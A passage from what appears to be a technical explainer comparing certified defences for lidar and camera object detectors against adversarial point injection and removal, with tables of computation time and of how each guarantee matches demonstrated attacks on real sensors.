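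The guarantee would therefore mean that an attack in one direction can't hide a car in another. That has some value, since a detector's features can depend on distant parts of the scene. But in the removal tests on real sensors, the attackers aimed at the object itself.

A detector may also miss an object at the edge of a deleted sector, such as a car, even if most of the object's points remain. *Explainability-Aware Frustum Attack* (You, Xu and Demetriou, 2026) found that lidar detectors rely on a small part of the space around an object, and the deleted sector could include that part.

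Deleting sectors doesn't help against phantoms either. ObjectSeeker's rule keeps extra boxes from altered images, so it would also keep a phantom. Accepting only boxes that appear in every altered scan would remove any phantom that fits into the attacked sector, but it would also remove every real car that fits into a deleted sector, since both disappear when their sector is deleted. To tell them apart, the system would need information about that sector from another source, such as a camera.

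### Ten scans a second

PointPillars processed 62 scans a second on 2018 hardware. At that rate, a detector can make about six passes through its network before the lidar delivers the next scan. The table shows how long each method's passes would take at that speed.

| Method | Passes | Time at 62 passes a second |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving out 36 sectors | 37 | 0.6 s |
| ObjectSeeker, 30 lines each way | 121 | 2 s |
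| Fixed groups, as tested on single objects | 400 | 6 s |
| Median smoothing of an image detector | 2,000 | 32 s |
| Random subsets, as tested on single objects | 10,000 | 2.7 minutes |
| Huang and colleagues' rotation certificate | 600,000 | 2.7 hours |

These times are overestimates for subsets and groups, since each pass processes far fewer points than a full scan contains. With fixed groups, all the passes together process each point only once, so the main obstacle is the small number of points per group, not the computation.

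Random methods also need a minimum number of passes to prove anything. If six passes all give the same answer, they show with 99.9 percent confidence only that this answer would win at least 32 percent of all possible votes. Proving a majority at that confidence takes ten matching passes, and proving a large lead takes many more.

Huang and colleagues calculate their certificate before the car goes on the road, so the calculation doesn't have to be as fast as the lidar's scanning. But the smoothed detector it describes has to run in the car, and it needs many noisy copies of every scan.

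Extra hardware makes the masking methods feasible. ObjectSeeker took 40 milliseconds per image on eight graphics cards, with 10 lines each way and smaller images. DetectorGuard needs only about two passes, and took 101 milliseconds on one card and 56 on two. Leaving out 36 sectors would need about six cards at the 2018 speed. Xiang and colleagues also suggest defending only some of the images in a video. If a car defended one scan a second, it would travel 17 metres between protected scans at 60 km/h.

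### Guarantees beside demonstrated attacks

The street figures in the table are the ceilings calculated above for a car with 100 points.

| Guarantee | Tested on | What it covers | Nearest attack on a real sensor | Covers that attack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise on every coordinate (Chu and colleagues) | Single objects | Shifts totalling about 24 cm on a car | Interference that shifts each point by up to 10 cm, or 17 m in total | No |
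| Noise at many simulated angles and distances (Huang and colleagues) | Simulated streets | The car ahead turning by up to 30° or standing 10–15 m away | None, since it allows no false or missing points | Not applicable |
| Random subsets (Liu and colleagues) | Single objects | 441 added points out of 10,000; at most 29 on a street | 60 to 7,950 added points | Not on a street |
| Fixed groups (Zhang, Jia and colleagues) | Single objects | 200 added or removed points with 400 groups; about 18 added on a street | 60 to 7,950 added points | Not on a street |
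| Detection or alarm (Xiang and Mittal) | Camera images | Hiding an object with one small patch | None on a lidar | Not applicable |
| Masked images (Xiang and colleagues) | Camera images | Hiding an object with one patch that leaves part of it visible | None on a lidar | Not applicable |
| Leaving out sectors | Nothing yet | Hiding an object by any change in another 20° sector | Removal of 96–100% of the points in a 20° sector | Only for objects outside the sector |
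| Any guarantee from one lidar scan | – | At most an alarm if every point on an object is gone | Removal of up to 100% of a pedestrian's points | Not with a box |
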